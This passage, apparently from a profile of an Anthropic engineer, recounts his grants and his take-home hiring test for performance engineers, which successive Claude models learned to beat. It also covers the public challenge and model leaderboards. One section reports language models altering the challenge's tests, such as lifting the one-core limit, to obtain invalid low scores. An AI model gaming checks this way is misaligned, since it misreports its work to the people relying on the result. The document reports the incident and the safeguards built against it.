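Both grants also benefited Anthropic. Manifund noted that Hume and Hubinger, its two regrantors from the company, were willing to pay for the talent that MATS brings "to their company and field". MATS lists Anthropic among the employers of its graduates. Anthropic's interpretability team had learned from Hobbhahn and Sharkey, and Apollo later tested the company's models. Hume knew these people and their work through his job, and regranting is designed to use that kind of private knowledge. But a critic who thinks Anthropic makes AI more dangerous would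 give him less credit for funding the training of its future staff than for funding an independent organisation to test its models.

Hume does not seem to have stayed active as a regrantor. He was not among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, though Hobbhahn was. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them from Hume.

In 2026 Manifund listed Hume among the people it wanted as regrantors, each of whom would have $50,000 to give if Manifund could raise $2 million. It listed him with employees of AI laboratories, and hoped some of them would put their own money into their budgets. Many people on the list had already agreed to take part, but Manifund did not yet know whether others were interested, and it didn't say whether Hume had agreed.

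## The hiring test that Claude kept beating

Hume's appeal for performance engineers in November 2023 attracted more promising candidates than Anthropic's staff had time to interview. He spent two weeks designing a timed take-home test that candidates complete alone on their own computers, and Anthropic began using it in early 2024. By January 2026 more than 1,000 people had completed it, and dozens of them worked at the company. Over the same two years, successive Claude models matched most of the candidates and then the best of them, and Hume redesigned the test twice.

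### What he wanted from it

Hume thought a take-home test suited performance engineering, though he acknowledges that take-homes have a bad reputation because many use generic problems that bore good engineers and fail to distinguish between them. Performance engineers have to understand unfamiliar systems and build debugging tools, and a normal 50-minute interview leaves little time for either. Hume's candidates had four hours and worked in their own editor with nobody watching.

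Hume wanted a problem that resembled the job, required no specialist knowledge and was fun. He also avoided problems that depended on a single insight, since a good engineer can miss one through bad luck. Candidates could find so many separate improvements that even the strongest would not have time to try all their ideas.

Candidates could also use AI. Anthropic's general rule was stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that applicants could use AI on their résumés and cover letters but not in interviews or most assessments. Hume made an exception because engineers use AI at work and because he expected, correctly for a little over a year, that a long problem would be too hard for a model to finish alone, so a candidate's own skill would still show.

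### The simulated chip

Candidates speed up a program for an accelerator that exists only as a Python simulation. Their score is the number of clock cycles (a chip's basic time steps) the program takes, so lower is better.

Hume modelled the chip loosely on Google's TPUs. An ordinary processor automatically keeps recently used data nearby, but on this chip the programmer has to copy each number from main memory into a small scratch memory before calculating with it. The chip can carry out several instructions in one cycle if the programmer packs them together. Its vector instructions do the same arithmetic on eight numbers at once. The original version also had several cores, separate processors that can share the work.

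trirpi, an engineer who works on low-level AI code and wrote a guide to the version Anthropic later released, lists what its single core can do in each cycle: 12 calculations on single numbers, six vector calculations, two loads from main memory, two stores back to it, and one instruction that jumps elsewhere in the program or chooses between values. The scratch memory holds 1,536 numbers.

Suppose a program has to double 64 numbers in main memory. Each number needs a load, an addition and a store, so at one instruction per cycle the job takes 64 × 3 = 192 cycles, ignoring the work of keeping track of addresses. Vector instructions handle the numbers in eight groups of eight, which cuts the total to 8 × 3 = 24 cycles. Packing lets the chip load some groups while it doubles and stores others. A result becomes available only in the following cycle, so the best schedule for groups A to H is:

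| Cycle | Load | Double | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | | |
| 2 | C, D | A, B | |
| 3 | E, F | C, D | A, B |
| 4 | G, H | E, F | C, D |
| 5 | | G, H | E, F |
| 6 | | | G, H |

The program now takes six cycles instead of 192, and the arithmetic is the same.

The real task is harder to rearrange. In the released version, 256 numbers each take 16 steps through a binary tree, whose 2,047 branching points, or nodes, each hold a random value. At every node, the program combines the number with the node's value, scrambles the result with a fixed series of operations, and goes left if the scrambled result is even or right if it is odd. After reaching the bottom, it returns to the top. The program can't determine a number's next node until it finishes the scrambling, though it can work on other numbers in the meantime. Hume chose a task unrelated to deep learning because most performance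 engineers had not worked on deep learning yet.

Memory is the main obstacle. A vector load fetches eight neighbouring values, but the numbers soon scatter across the tree, so the obvious program fetches node values one by one. That requires 256 × 16 = 4,096 loads. At two loads per cycle, they take at least 2,048 cycles, however well the programmer packs everything else.

A program can get around this limit by keeping the values from the top few levels in scratch memory and choosing between them instead of loading them again. There are few values to keep, since every number starts at the same top node, the next level has only two nodes, and the one below that has four. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a solver's step-by-step account, calculates that doing this for the top four levels halves the number of loads, because the numbers pass through those levels twice in their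 16 steps.

### How Claude caught up

The test seemed to work well at first. One applicant from the Twitter appeal scored far above everyone else, joined in early February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume concludes that the test predicted job performance. One impressive recruit is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic could not see how the people it rejected would have performed. His better evidence is that several of the team's top engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés.

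By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any candidate had managed in four hours. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with a live interview question he wrote in 2023, which depended more on problem-solving than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to Claude.

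For version 2 of the take-home, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the new starting point for candidates. He tidied the starting code, gave the chip new features and removed the multiple cores, which Claude had already learned to exploit. The new starting point is 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the unoptimized program, according to the notes to the released test (Anthropic, 2026). Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because candidates struggled to find a free half-day, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

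Version 2 lasted several months. Hume then watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it had concluded that memory speed ruled out further progress. Most people conclude the same, probably because of the limit on loads. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it thought for a while and found the trick. After two hours, it had matched the best score a human had reached in that time.

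His hint makes that session a generous test of the model. But Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 in a "harness", software that lets a model spend much more computation on a problem, and there it beat the best two-hour human score clearly. The published results all come from models that started with version 2's code:

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
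| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Far more than two hours, with extra computation |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Opus 4.5's score improved by only 6% when it had 11.5 hours instead of two. Hume wrote that the best human solution with no time limit was substantially faster than anything Claude had produced, though Anthropic has kept the human figure secret.

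### Why he did not ban AI

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He replied that a ban would be hard to enforce. He also felt that, since people were still vital to his team's work, he should be able to find a test where they could stand out while using AI as they would on the job. He was not ready to accept that people have an advantage only on tasks longer than a few hours.

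The results from version 2 partly support him. The person with the best two-hour score, about 1,790 cycles, had relied heavily on Claude 4 and steered it. Opus 4 only reached 2,164 cycles after many hours working alone, so a good engineer was adding a lot to the model at that stage.

Other colleagues wanted to keep the problem and pass only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. Hume thought two hours was too short for that. People typically spend half that time understanding the problem, while Claude starts optimizing almost at once. A candidate trying to direct Claude would always be catching up with its latest changes, and the best strategy might be to sit back and watch. This objection does not apply to a test without a deadline. For its public challenge, Anthropic adopted a rule like the one his colleagues proposed, inviting anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their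 code and a résumé.

*Interviewing in the age of AI* (2026), an essay that cites Hume's, argues more broadly for keeping AI out of most interviews. It says that employers should look for abilities that take years to build, and that people can learn to use AI well quickly. If a candidate hands most of the thinking to a model, the interviewer ends up assessing the model. The essay compares writing ever harder take-homes to setting harder mental arithmetic while still allowing calculators, and considers it "a lost battle" for companies that can't test every new model.

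Anthropic is better placed than most companies, since Hume can try a problem on Claude models before anyone outside has them. But candidates may also use other companies' models, which he can't test in advance. The essay recommends following any take-home with a live discussion in which candidates explain their work and adapt it to new requirements. This would expose people who don't understand what they submitted, but it would also take up interviewers' time, which Hume designed the test to save. The essay offers no data on which approach leads to better hires, and says a proper experiment would be almost impossible.

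### From realistic problems to strange ones

Hume worried that Opus 4.5 would also solve whatever he designed next, or that he would have to make it too hard for anyone to finish in two hours. But Claude could build new problems quickly, so he tried one based on a difficult piece of his own work at Anthropic. The task was to transpose a grid of data on a TPU, turning its rows into columns, while avoiding bank conflicts, which happen when several requests go to the same section of memory at once and have to queue.

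Claude built the simplified test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then sidestepped the problem by rearranging the whole calculation so that the data could stay where it was. This would not have worked in Hume's real case, so he changed the test to rule it out. The model then made some progress but missed the best solution, so the test looked ready. When Hume checked again with a longer thinking budget, the model solved the problem completely.

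Hume decided he had picked the wrong subject. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude had plenty of training data on them, whereas Hume had worked out his solution from first principles. To give people an advantage over Claude, he needed a problem unlike anything in that data, even if it no longer closely resembled the job.

His model was the programming games by the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, players write programs for several small chips, each with room for about 10 instructions and one or two stored values. With so little memory, players use tricks such as storing information in the program's current position. For instance, a program can record that a switch is on by running the part of its code that handles that case.

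Hume's new test is a set of puzzles with a tiny instruction set, in which candidates try to use as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried. He added more, and had colleagues confirm that people who knew the problem less well than he did could still beat Claude. He supplied no debugging tools. Candidates can print intermediate values or ask a model to build a proper debugger in a few minutes, and their choice is part of what the test measures. This partly answers the worry that using AI hides a candidate's own ability, because candidates still have to decide what to ask for.

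Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues has outscored every applicant so far. He gives no figures, and agreement with past work doesn't show that the puzzles predict future work. His theory of why Claude does poorly on them also rests on few cases. The transposition problem had also seemed too hard for Claude until he gave the model more time to think.

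Hume regretted the change, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". He says his engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. The puzzles therefore measure most of them only indirectly, on the assumption that people who handle strange problems well will also be good at the job.

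The original test was also a simplification. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an outside assessment, notes that every instruction on the simulated chip takes one cycle and that the task involves no cache effects or branching code. It calls the test "an OK proxy" for real compiler engineering and describes it as much better without the two-hour limit.

### The open challenge

Anthropic released the original test in January 2026 for anyone to try without a time limit. The public version starts with the unoptimized program, which takes 147,734 cycles, but it uses version 2's chip, so final scores can be compared with the published ones.

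Anthropic warned on 21 January that every solution below 1,300 cycles received on the first day was invalid, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In one typical cheat, a model finds code for several cores in the simulator and writes a program to use them, but the program runs no faster. The model then changes the setting that deliberately limits the chip to one core. It may treat this as ordinary debugging, but the resulting score is invalid.

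Anthropic asks entrants to run a command that confirms the test folder is unchanged, and then use the cycle count from the official tests. The investment firm Paradigm, which hosts a community leaderboard, is stricter. Its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* explains that an entrant's code only generates the list of instructions, which trusted software then checks and runs. The software repeats the task with nine sets of random data and records the worst result.

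People soon beat Claude's published scores. The solver in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, whose first attempt took 2,107 cycles, had reached 1,218 by 9 February. Most of the work went into a small compiler that packed the instructions automatically. Choosing between stored values for the top of the tree and changing the order in which the program handled its inputs brought the count down to 1,548. The largest later gain came from the 12 single-number units, which had been idle. Eight of them together can do one vector calculation, so using all 12 raised the chip's capacity from 6 vector calculations per cycle to 7.5 and cut the program from 1,498 cycles to 1,240.

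The same account estimates a minimum for this approach. Each of the 4,096 steps needs at least 16 operations, and the chip can do 60 per cycle, which gives

4,096 × 16 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,092 cycles.

A faster program has to do less arithmetic. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* described ways to remove operations and stated in February that a program could finish in under 1,000 cycles.

Beating Claude's launch score did not require expertise. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes how a newcomer started with no idea what the code meant, used a chatbot as a teacher and finished at 1,474 cycles, just good enough to qualify for Anthropic's invitation to apply. Hume could fairly see this as evidence that the newcomer can learn quickly with AI. It also suggests that a fixed threshold becomes a weaker measure of a candidate's existing skill as the available help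 improves. Anthropic had warned that new models might change what it found impressive.

Other companies' models produced mixed results. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised its own programs. It reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour, for $3, then barely improved in two more hours. That score is close to Opus 4's and just above the 2,048-cycle minimum set by loads, so probably neither model made much use of the trick for avoiding loads.

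In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better with almost no guidance. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* reports that it reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours, well ahead of the best human score for that time, and later stalled at 1,347. Claude Opus 4.6 took over and reached 1,280 before it also stalled, still behind the solver's 1,218 from the previous month.

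That lead disappeared later in 2026. Paradigm lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after a four-hour attempt, the time limit Hume originally gave human candidates. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,378 in three hours. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 when it kept revising its work for 48 hours. Each figure comes from one run, and Paradigm cautions that repeat attempts may differ.

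Hume claimed that people, given enough time, still had an advantage over the models of January 2026, and the evidence then supported him. Fable 5 later beat the 1,218-cycle solution to this problem, getting below 1,000 cycles in an afternoon. Anthropic has not disclosed the best human score, so we can't tell whether Fable 5 beat that too. By then, people had been publishing solutions and explanations for months, and a newer model could have learned from them. By Hume's own reasoning, the old test is therefore a poor guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems. His replacement puzzles would be a better guide, but Anthropic released only the original.
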